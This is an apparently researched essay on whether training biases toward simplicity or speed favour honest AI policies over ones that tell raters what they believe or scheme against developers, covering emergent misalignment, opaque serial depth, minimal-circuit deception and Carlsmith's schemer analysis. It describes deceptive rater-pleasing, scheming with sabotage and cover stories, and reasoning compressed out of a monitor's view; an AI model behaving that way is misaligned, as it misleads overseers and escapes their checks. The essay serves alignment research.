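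A uniform prior over programs of one fixed length still favours simple methods. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) gives every program the same number of bits and the same starting probability. The bits a method doesn't need can take any value, so more programs implement a method that needs fewer bits. Among 1,000-bit programs, 2^900 implement a method that needs 100 bits, and 2^800 implement one that needs 200 bits. The shorter method is therefore 2^100 times as probable, even without an explicit penalty for length.

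Bushnaq also limits the memory and stops every program after a set number of steps. For any program that fits these limits, the learner's total prediction error is at most that program's own error plus its length in bits. Running time matters only at the cutoff, so the faster of two policies with the same length in bits isn't favoured if both finish. This supports Belrose on speed, and the setup also meets the request for a fixed-size formalism.

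For networks, Bushnaq uses volume in parameter space in place of copies of a program. The description length of a parameter setting depends on the fraction of all settings within some range that behave almost exactly like it on every possible input. If that fraction is 2^(−1,000), the description length is 1,000 bits. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the settings in that range then obeys a similar bound, with a small added tolerance.

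This bound holds even when the kind of input changes, for example when a clever thief attacks a vault that only clumsy thieves have attacked before. It doesn't solve the SmartVault problem, however, because it assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels, and the owners can't provide those for tampering they can't detect. Even with correct labels, a 10,000-bit honest policy would allow the learner up to about 10,000 bits of error before it had to settle on honest answers.

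Real networks are only conjectured to have anything like this prior. Bushnaq guesses that a program with enough time and memory can imitate any network if it is lengthened to describe the network's design. The reverse is probably false in general, because the definition of a network is loose enough to include a family of polynomials. It might hold for designs that can run arbitrary programs, such as transformers that write out their reasoning, but the proof turned out to be harder than Bushnaq expected. The theorem also describes an ideal learner, whereas gradient descent follows one path through the settings. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* disputes that singular learning theory, the theory behind the volume measure, explains generalisation in neural networks at all.

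### Small weights

If a network's size and running time are fixed, training can still favour smaller weights. Developers commonly add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used it to explain why some small networks learning a task such as addition on a clock face first memorise the training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begin to answer new examples correctly.

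Varma and colleagues propose that the network contains two competing methods, memorising and a more general method. A method is efficient if it gives the right answer high confidence with little total weight. Memorising needs more weight for each new example, while the general method needs about the same weight however many examples there are. The general method is slower to learn, but if the training set is large enough, it is more efficient and eventually replaces memorising. As this explanation predicts, they also observed that a network that has learned the general method loses it when training continues on too few examples.

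Experiments on emergent misalignment come closest to a contest between two policies in a language model. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful data from one narrow domain, such as bad medical advice, and it starts to give "evil" answers to unrelated questions. The model could instead have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict the broader change.

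The 2025 post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes how researchers produced that narrow model by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice and answered general questions normally, so the narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is more efficient, meaning it fits the training data better for a weight change of a given size, and more stable, meaning its fit worsens less when researchers perturb those weights.

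A reader of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* suggested that narrow misalignment is harder because a model that behaves badly only in some conditions has to connect its behaviour to features of the input, while a change of personality applies everywhere. The reader added that some personalities are also conditional, since a model that games its training cheats on hard problems and behaves well on easy ones.

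This distinction matters when raters make predictable mistakes. A policy that is honest except on questions that raters get wrong resembles the narrow solution, since it needs a condition for each kind of mistake. "Say what the rater believes" is a single rule that fits all the labels, including the mistaken ones. A preference for small weight changes would favour the rater-pleasing policy, as long as pretraining has already given the model a good picture of what raters believe. When the labels contain no mistakes, honesty is also a single rule, and the outcome depends on which rule needs the smaller weight change.

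Researchers could measure this on a task where they know the truth and can predict the raters' judgments. They could train one copy of a model to be honest and another to please raters, then compare how well each fits the shared labels for a given change in the weights. The results would replace the invented figures of 10,000 and 1,000 bits with something closer to the quantity that training responds to.

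### Shallow computations

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti et al.) is one of two 2022 papers usually cited as evidence that training favors shallow solutions. It measures a network's effective depth, the earliest layer at which inputs can be classified by finding the nearest class average. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers left the effective depth almost unchanged. Replacing some of the labels with random ones increased it, so networks used more layers to fit noise than to fit patterns.

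Liu and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied tasks that seem to need one step after another. One example is working out whether a lamp, initially off, is on after a long list of moments at which somebody did or didn't press its switch. One can track the lamp's state through the list, or count all the presses at once and check whether the number is odd. A transformer can do the second in very few layers because attention combines information from many positions in parallel. The paper proves that every task of this type, in which the machine has a fixed number of states, has a shortcut whose depth grows at most with the logarithm of the list's length. Many have one of constant depth. Transformers learned such shortcuts in ordinary training, but the shortcuts could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

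Neither result clearly shows a preference for less depth. Liu's networks may have found shortcuts only because they had too few layers to follow the list one step at a time. Galanti's measure shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable, but the later layers still run. Depth does seem scarce, though, and width relatively plentiful. A rater-pleasing policy that considers many possible tricks in parallel would therefore fit a transformer better than one that follows a rater's reasoning step by step.

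### Dependence on the training path

Gradient descent can reach only solutions that lie downhill on the loss surface from its current parameters, and a network may end up with one solution because training reached it first. The comparison so far has ignored this by treating all finished solutions as equally reachable.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a model trained to collect gold coins. Suppose that training strongly favours simple goals, regardless of the path training takes, and that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal in the model's picture of the world. Training should then produce a model with this goal, even though its training never involved hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts such predictions and suspects that goals related to the training tasks are more likely.

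The evidence is mixed on how much the training path matters. In the experiment by Feng, Goodman and colleagues on admitting failure, changing only the random seed changed the outcome drastically. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports the opposite pattern. Across 29 learning schedules for one model trained on one harmful domain, it found no run that fitted the training data as well or better and was also better aligned in general.

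The two results are compatible if the training path matters most when solutions are nearly equal. In the first experiment, the reward did not depend on whether the model admitted failure, so whether it did was left to chance. In the second, the general solution fitted the data more efficiently, and the training schedules kept leading to it. Either case could apply to the honest and rater-pleasing policies. If the labels have no errors and the two policies need similar weight changes, the pretrained network's tendencies could determine which one training produces.

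### How much thinking fits in one pass

The computation in a single pass is fixed, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, such as two written words. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* steps.

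Their worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four products in pairs and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output layer multiplies and adds, which takes three steps, so the depth is at most nine. The same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27B version, each at its maximum text length. The true depths could be lower, because another circuit might compute the same outputs in fewer steps.

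Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width of the network's internal state, *S* the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text adds 60 steps and doubling the width adds 240, but doubling the layers doubles the depth. Among the open models they examined that write out their reasoning, none exceeded 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

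Complexity theorists expect that some problems cannot be solved within such a depth limit. Under widely believed conjectures, planning ahead in a standard model of decisions under uncertainty takes only polynomial time, but no low-depth circuit can do it. A policy that had to simulate a rater's long chain of planning might therefore not fit in one forward pass. Speed would then constrain which policies are possible, but it would not favor shorter computations among those that fit.

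To measure this limit, researchers ask models to answer without writing any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 sets of tasks. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model solves half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. The equivalent horizon for software tasks with written reasoning doubled about twice as fast, and the researchers attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

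OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went well beyond this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 task sets. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all, which lowered the main estimate from about 150 minutes to 19. On the 16 sets that gave usable individual estimates, the median was only two to three minutes, so the improvement is uneven.

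Two of the task sets bear on modelling other people. Sally-Anne tests, named after a classic psychology experiment, ask where someone thinks an object is when they didn't see it being moved. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 59 percent correctly and Astra 99 percent. In a test of chained lookups of up to ten steps, where each answer determines the next lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent and Astra 100 percent. One pass through a current network is enough to work out what someone believes, at least in simple cases. The SmartVault's human simulator faces a harder version of this task.

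#### Capacity as a price

Extra computation within a pass does carry a penalty if the network is short of capacity. In another test, the researchers added meaningless counting numbers to Astra's prompts, which gives the network more positions to compute in but no new information. With 500 of these numbers, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1 percent. But more positions don't always help. Adding ten numbers lowered its score by 14.2 points on a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers.

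When a network is short of capacity, computation used to model the rater is unavailable for the task, so the extra step makes a rater-pleasing policy less accurate. This partly answers the fixed-computation objection, because training can reward a policy that leaves capacity for useful work even though it can't reward one for finishing early. The pressure against rater-pleasing should be strongest on hard questions that use all of the network's capacity, and close to zero on easy ones. The same pressure acts against honesty when finding the truth takes more computation than modeling the rater.

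#### Designs that raise the ceiling

Developers can also raise the ceiling by letting a network reuse its layers. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses such a method, which it called recurrent depth. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticised the reporting. Pachocki also said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that reusing layers adds computation before each written word, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that computes more in each pass may simply need fewer words.

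Other designs would raise the ceiling on depth much further. Some feed the network's internal state back into it in place of a written word, so the total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of steps. A thousand steps of the 60-layer network above would have a depth of 4.92 million. Depth can also depend on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text repeatedly, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

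With designs like these, a serial simulation of a rater would fit between two readable points, so the ceiling would not favour honesty even in cases where it otherwise might.

### What written reasoning costs

Written reasoning already carries a speed penalty because each token takes another pass through the model. Developers can subtract from the reward for each token during training, and customers pay by the token afterwards. According to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor but far less per task. This suggests that developers gain a lot from models that reach their answers in fewer tokens.

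This penalty applies directly to a rater-pleasing policy that writes out its thoughts about the rater. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 of them consider what the rater wants to hear, removing those 200 saves 10 percent of the tokens, a far larger signal than the 0.9 percent saving in the earlier example of a whole network.

But a model can save the same 200 tokens and still do the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues describe a training method that gradually shortens a model's written reasoning until the model does several steps in a single forward pass. The network's depth doesn't change, because the steps fit into layers it was already running. A token penalty can therefore make a model stop writing about raters while it continues to model them. Developers would see shorter reasoning whether or not the model had stopped modeling raters.

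When serial reasoning about a rater is too long to fit in one pass, the model has to write it down, which uses tokens and lets a monitor read it. This is the most practical advantage that favoring speed gives honesty, but it applies only against elaborate deception and shrinks as models fit more reasoning into one pass. Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes' worth of hidden reasoning might be enough to decide something like whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not to make complex long-term plans.

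### Predictions for the two policies

Each proposed preference can favour either policy. The outcome depends on facts about the model and its raters that mostly remain unmeasured.

| If training favours | Honesty wins when | Rater-pleasing wins when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple functions | True answers form the simpler pattern | The raters' answers form the simpler pattern |
| Short programs within a fixed budget | Translation is as short as a pointer to the rater, or simulating the rater exceeds the budget | The pointer is shorter and the simulation fits |
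| Small weights | Pretraining has left a strong, easily used signal of what is true | The signal of what people believe is stronger, or the labels contain predictable mistakes |
| Shallow computations | The truth is available at an earlier layer than the rater's reaction | A stored rule or a parallel simulation predicts the reaction quickly |
| Solutions near the starting point | The pretrained model already tends to report its own picture of the world | It already tends to answer as people would |
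| Fewer written tokens | Predicting the rater takes written steps and finding the truth doesn't | Finding the truth takes written steps and predicting the rater doesn't |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Evidence for a preference for simple functions is strong in small networks, and the comparison of narrow and general misalignment supports a preference for small weight changes in language models. Under either preference, mistakes in the labels matter. In the experiments on weak supervisors, strong students stopped correcting their supervisors once they could copy an opinion from the prompt. A preference for small weight changes would predict this when the pointer is that easy to use.

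The evidence for a preference for speed is weaker. Within a single forward pass, there is no reason for training to favour the policy that computes less unless the network has too little depth or capacity. A per-token penalty on written reasoning does favour less computation, but whether that helps the honest or the rater-pleasing policy depends on the question. Checking the total on the thousand-entry invoice may take written additions, so the penalty favours the rater-pleasing answer there.

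## Where speed priors fail

Training by itself gives fast policies little advantage, but developers can add a penalty on computation. Even a penalty that favours an honest policy could do harm if that policy works only on cases like those in training. The penalty may also affect only the outermost level of a model, because a fast policy may search for its own methods at run time and choose among them by a standard other than speed.

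### Fast methods that fit only the training cases

A penalty on time can favour shortcuts that leave out work the training data never required, even when the penalty is too weak to select a table of memorised answers. Suppose a program adds two numbers digit by digit in a loop, checking after each digit whether any are left. If every number in the training data has 20 digits, a faster program contains 20 copies of the loop's instructions and skips the checks, but it fails on numbers with 21 digits.

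*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a similar example with spheres bouncing in a cube. With 1,000 spheres, a simulation that checks every pair for collisions has to check 499,500 pairs at each step. If spheres mostly hit their close neighbours during training, a faster model could store a fixed list of ten neighbours for each sphere and check only about 5,000 pairs. A simplicity prior favours checking every pair, because that rule is shorter to describe than the lists, while a speed prior favours the lists. Once the spheres mix, the faster model lets some of them pass through each other.

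The same kind of shortcut could make an honest policy give false answers. Suppose no training episode in the SmartVault involves a fake diamond. A translator could then save time by checking only whether the predictor's state contains something hard and transparent on the pedestal, not whether it is a diamond. If a thief left a glass replica, this translator would answer that the diamond is safe. It would give the same answer as a human simulator, even though it reads the predictor's state and does not model a rater.

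Hubinger replies to the sphere example that more diverse data may solve the problem. He expects a model trained with a prior on circuit size to handle collisions at new positions within a region, and to learn the general rule if the training data contain enough mixing. The correct method needn't be slow either, since a program can sort the spheres into grid cells at each step and check only neighbouring cells. This takes somewhat more work than using a fixed list but still works after mixing. In the SmartVault, however, more diverse data would have to include convincing fakes, and the owners lack labels for those.

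Testing for generalisation during training, as Colognese suggests, may not help much either. A commenter on *Deception I ain't got time for that* objected that the speed prior would still favour the smallest change that passes the test. If a lookup table holds a million answers and the test has 10,000 new questions, that change may be to add 10,000 entries. The test works better if developers keep replacing the questions, because the table then has to keep growing.

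The commenter who pointed out that signals take time to cross space proposed instead a prior over circuits laid out in three dimensions, where longer wires take more time and more room. This would discourage giant tables even under a very strong preference for speed. Hubinger thought this was basically a prior on circuit size. He also argued that it is unfair to compare speed priors with an ideal simplicity prior, because nobody can implement the ideal prior competitively. Compared with priors that people can use, a speed penalty might not make generalisation worse.

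### The smallest network that fits

The main experimental evidence against speed priors comes from double descent. As developers make a network larger, its error on new examples often falls, then rises, then falls again. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit all its training data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported this pattern in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) for several kinds of network, on image recognition and translation.

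Hubinger uses a network's size as a rough measure of its speed, because larger networks do more computation. By this measure, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one, which is at the peak in test loss. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he showed a graph of translation models with internal representations of different sizes. The smallest models that fitted the training data had the worst test loss on the graph.

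Researchers have a fairly good idea of what goes wrong at the threshold. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes an experiment on image classifiers of different widths, trained with 20 percent of the labels wrong. Networks at the threshold fitted the labels, but small changes to a training image could change their output a lot. Much wider networks also fitted the wrong labels, but their outputs changed smoothly around each image. In Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, very small models stored individual data points when they had little data and general features when they had more, and double descent appeared in the transition between the two.

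*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the threshold as the point where parameter settings that fit the data perfectly first appear, forming a thin, low-dimensional set. Training has few solutions to find there, so a preference for simple functions can make little difference. This agrees with Hubinger's explanation that larger networks do better because they can spend more computation on a simpler algorithm. He predicted that the peak would disappear if researchers could make models available to training in order of simplicity instead of size.

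*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) similarly interprets the second fall in error as a compression phase, in which the network discards irrelevant details.

#### Width, depth and perfect fit

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that double descent experiments vary a network's width, which hardly affects its speed because units in the same layer can be computed in parallel. Hubinger replied that the argument may hold for total computation but not for depth. Studies of how performance scales with size find that networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform equally well, so developers could penalise depth heavily without losing much performance.

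*Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that, among image networks that already fit their training data, test loss fell as depth increased, then rose once depth passed a certain point. A depth penalty might therefore improve generalisation if it removes only unnecessary layers, but could harm it if it selects the shallowest possible network.

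The argument also assumes that a speed prior selects the smallest network that fits the data *perfectly*. Carlsmith mentions AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data perfectly, so the double descent peak in test error near perfect fit is weak evidence about them. Later training on human ratings uses much less data, which a large model might fit perfectly, so double descent could matter more there.

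But developers don't have to require a perfect fit. If they penalize both circuit size and errors, training can leave a mislabelled example unfitted when fitting it would take too many extra gates. This would help with raters' careless mistakes, but much less with mistakes that follow from their beliefs, because a small model of those beliefs fits many mistakes at once.

### Short laws and fast brains

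Hubinger also argues that simplicity priors suit the physical world better than speed priors. The laws of quantum mechanics are short (the equation summarising the standard model of particle physics fits on a page), but simulating them takes an enormous amount of computation. Physicists know faster approximations that give nearly the same results, but there is no sign that physical systems follow them. In his talk, Hubinger claimed that real-world data in general follows something like a simplicity prior, and that models forced to be fast will therefore generalise badly.

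He replies that this argument may not apply to things selected to save energy. More computation uses more energy, so evolution tends to favour organisms that compute little. The human brain has a great deal of memory close to where it computes but works slowly through steps that depend on one another, so storing information is easy for it and long chains of reasoning are hard. A speed prior might therefore be good at modelling brains. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* adds that strong models are very unlikely to answer everyday questions by simulating physics from the bottom up.

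This reply could do more harm than good when the choice is between honesty and rater-pleasing, because a prior that makes human brains easy to model could also make raters easy to simulate. Hubinger considers the more hopeful idea that people should welcome a prior like the brain's, since that prior produced human values. He answers that much of what makes those values good may come from information that evolution built into the brain, which a speed prior alone would not supply.

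### The fastest circuit may search for its own method

Christiano argued that the simplest program for a difficult task could be a schemer, but left open whether the fastest one could be. There was reason to hope it couldn't, since a schemer has to spend time checking whether training is over and a straightforward program doesn't. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) measured speed by circuit size, so the fastest program is the smallest circuit. He argued that the hope fails if this program learns while it runs.

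The argument has four steps.

1. Take a large set of tasks for which the quickest approach is to learn a method from the input. One might be "classify this image according to these labelled examples". The smallest circuit that performs well enough on the whole set searches for a policy that suits the task it is given, then runs that policy.
2. Suppose that, on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
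3. Combine the tasks into one large task. Each episode starts in a state from one of the original tasks, allows only the actions available in that task, gives the same rewards and never leads to a different task.
4. A circuit meets the performance requirement on the combined task exactly when it meets the requirement on the original set. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore the same learning circuit, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever an episode comes from the bad task.

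The second step needs a reason why a fast circuit would find a deceptive policy even if the fastest policy for each task is honest. Hubinger's reason is that the fastest search stops at a method it can find quickly, which is likely to be simple, instead of looking for the fastest method.

As an invented example, suppose a circuit searches for a method, and testing each candidate takes 10 million operations. It finds a simple method after 1,000 tests, and that method takes 10 million operations to run. A faster method takes only 1 million operations to run, but it has a longer description and turns up after a million tests. Finding the faster method saves 9 million operations when the circuit runs it, but adds almost 10 trillion operations of searching. A penalty on the circuit's total computation therefore favours stopping at the simple method, even if that method is rater-pleasing and the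 faster one is honest.

A commenter on Hubinger's post noticed that the formal proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It works for any property a policy might have, whether or not the circuit does any searching. It proves only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property too. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task. So the combination in steps 3 and 4 is sound, but the argument's strength depends on the assumptions in steps 1 and 2.

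#### Why not hard-code the result?

Shah questioned the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, not because learning is the fastest way. A direct program, if one exists, is faster than one that first learns and then acts. The pressure for speed that is supposed to remove deceptive reasoning should therefore also remove the search and leave only its result. For a set of tasks, the circuit could identify which task it has and run a stored policy for it.

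Hubinger had anticipated part of this in a footnote. A lookup table may be the smallest circuit for a few tasks, but it grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. In reply to Shah, he gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He said he would be surprised if anything were much faster than a method like gradient descent for a large enough set of such functions. Storing the answer for every function would take too many gates, and even looking up an answer in such a large table could be slow.

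Shah agreed that a table would fail on an infinite set of inputs, but he expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He thought of learning as what one does when one doesn't know enough to write down those heuristics.

The convex example supports Hubinger on one point, since it shows that a fast program may have to search when the answer depends on details in its input. But that program searches for a number, which can't be deceptive, whereas step 2 needs a search over policies complicated enough to please a rater or hide a goal. Nobody has shown that the fastest circuit for a realistic task performs such a search. Modern language models learn from examples in their prompts, which makes learning at run time more plausible than it seemed in 2019, but they aren't minimal circuits, so their behaviour doesn't settle what the fastest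 circuit would do.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a guarantee based on simplicity could fail in the same way, because the simplest search program needn't use the same measure of simplicity as the prior that selected it.

### Priors that pass themselves on

A solution would be a forwarding prior, which is a prior that passes itself on. If training with such a prior selects a model that runs its own search for methods, that search also uses the prior. In 2022 James Lucassen, with Hubinger as a mentor, tried several ways to construct one. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports that none of them solved the problem.

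Lucassen started with dovetailing, a simple search that resembles Schmidhuber's FAST and stops when one of its programs solves the task. At each stage, the search adds some number of programs and gives them some number of steps. The ratio between these two numbers acts as an exchange rate between program length and running time. A rate would be self-forwarding if the best search under it used that same rate.

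The length of a search program changes erratically with the ratio. Writing down 50:100 takes about 1 bit because it reduces to 1:2, while 51:100 takes about 12 bits. A small change in the outer prior can therefore make a very different search the best one, so Lucassen couldn't show that a self-forwarding rate exists.

#### Circuits without reuse

One attempt seems to have worked, but it has a major drawback. Lucassen required circuits to be trees, in which each gate sends its output to only one place, although any number of gates can read the same input. The smallest tree for a set of tasks then has to contain a separate tree for each task. If one of these were larger than necessary, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole tree, so each must already be as small as possible. Lucassen had no formal proof, but this argument suggests that the prior constrains every part of the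 circuit.

The drawback is that a tree can never reuse an intermediate result. In the ring of 20 bits described earlier, each bit depends on three bits from the previous round. A tree that applies the rule has to compute those three separately for every bit that needs them, so its size triples with each round. After ten rounds it needs 59,048 gates for a single output bit, while an ordinary circuit computes all 20 bits with 400 gates. From 14 rounds onwards, the tree is larger than a lookup table for that bit, which needs about 3 million gates. Ordinary circuit size doesn't favour the table until there are more than a million rounds.

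The tree prior therefore passes on a strong preference for memorising. Lucassen suspected that it would rule out almost all generalisation.

#### Making the inner search visible

Lucassen also tried to change what the penalty measures. In a typical search, testing the candidates takes far more time than running the winner, so a penalty on total time has little effect on which candidate wins. He considered giving the model a tool that runs a candidate program on training examples and returns its average score, and heavily discounting computation inside the tool. The winner's own running time would then make up more of the total. But a model might disguise other calculations as candidate programs to get the discount. The time spent generating candidates would also still count in full, which favours methods that are quick to write down.

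In another proposal, the model has two outputs. One states whether it is answering the question directly or handing it to a new program, and the other contains the answer or the program. Developers could follow the chain of programs to the last one and penalise only that program's running time. However, if the model knows which question the new program will receive, it can work out the answer itself, without any penalty on its own running time, and write a program that merely prints it. If the model knows nothing about the question, it has no basis for writing a specialised program.

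*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that any practical training method could always find the smallest circuit for a problem. Doing so is probably very hard, because under a conjecture in complexity theory, an easy method would make private-key cryptography impossible. Developers could settle for a circuit close to the smallest, but that would rule out dishonest circuits only if they were all larger than the one developers settled for.

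#### Help from the raters

Christiano has suggested that raters could help pass the prior on to the model's own searches. Suppose developers have a safe search method that penalises computation and works as well as ordinary search. A model trained with it might still run its own unsafe search to make a forecast that nobody can check for years. Raters would judge the forecast mainly by how well the model's method had done on practice questions. If they also understood why safe searches are better, they would prefer a forecast from a method that the model had found through a safe search, and their ratings would encourage the model to search safely too.

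Christiano thought it unclear whether a speed prior could work at several levels like this, but he didn't want researchers to avoid such approaches because of Hubinger's counterexample. The suggestion requires the raters to know which search the model ran, and a rater-pleasing model could describe a safe search that it never ran.

### From schemers to rater-pleasers

Much of this debate is about schemers, whose extra computation differs from that of a rater-pleasing policy. Carlsmith identifies three kinds of extra reasoning a schemer may need. It has to work out that performing well in training serves its own goals and check whether the time has come to act against its developers. If it also sabotages its work before then, it needs planning and a cover story.

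Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of how scheming's speed disadvantage compares with its simplicity advantage. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can do almost 10,000 steps in sequence. If it takes ten steps to decide to perform well, and useful work has to wait until then, scheming uses about 0.1 percent of the available steps. Scheming lets the model have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves at most 0.0001 percent of a trillion-parameter model's parameters. He therefore guesses that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity advantage. He calls the calculation hazy, though, and thinks that both differences could be lost in the noise of training. The network might also make the decision in parallel with useful work, without using extra sequential steps.

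Here is how the kinds of extra work compare for the two policies.

| Extra work | Schemer | Rater-pleasing policy | What memory can save |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding to perform well in training | Needed | Not needed, since training rewards pleasing the rater directly | Nearly all of it |
| Checking whether to act against the developers | Needed repeatedly | Not needed | Little, because circumstances change |
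| Working out what the rater will believe | Needed mainly when it lies | Needed for each question, unless a stored rule is enough | The rater's general beliefs, but not always the answer to a new question |
| Keeping a false story consistent | Needed when it lies | Needed if raters compare its answers | Some, if it can look up what it said before |

Carlsmith's 0.1 percent therefore doesn't apply to rater-pleasers, because it measures only the decision to perform well.

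Storing conclusions in memory weakens the speed argument in both cases, but more for schemers, because they can reuse the conclusion "perform well in training" for every question. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion takes up space, much as a goal does. Training might also keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, and the model would then no longer be a schemer. A schemer's check for an opportunity to act is harder to replace with a stored answer, especially if developers set traps that look like real opportunities.

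If a rater-pleasing policy needs a billion operations to infer what a particular rater knows, it can spread them over a million questions at 1,000 operations each, but it still has to apply that knowledge to each new question. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that there may be no effective speed prior at all for models with memory that lasts between tasks, because their whole training amounts to one long episode.

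The effort needed to deceive or simulate a rater also depends on the gap in ability between the model and the rater. In social deduction games such as Werewolf, where some players have secret roles, Carlsmith finds the deceptive roles much harder to play. But an adult can easily deceive children, and he thinks people who expect scheming to take little effort are imagining a similar gap. Raters who know much less than the model may likewise be easy to simulate, and their mistakes are the ones we should worry about most.

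A penalty on average computation could also produce a policy that is honest only on some questions. Hubinger expected this for schemers. Deceptive reasoning is extra work on an easy input, but it may be the easiest way to do well on an input that requires a lot of complex reasoning. A rater-pleaser could similarly answer honestly where the truth is easy to find and give the rater's opinion where it isn't.

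Hubinger's argument about inner search needs less adjustment, because its proof works for any property. One can replace "deceptive" with "gives the rater's opinion instead of the truth", and the model needs no hidden goal. Suppose a chatbot's prompt contains fifty of a user's earlier questions with the answers the user approved, and the chatbot has to infer from these how to answer the next one. If "say what this user believes" is the easiest rule to find that fits all fifty, a fast learner will adopt it, even if the developers' speed penalty favours honesty on questions that the chatbot answers without learning anything new. The SmartVault's reporter always translates the state of the same predictor, so it has much less need to learn at run time.
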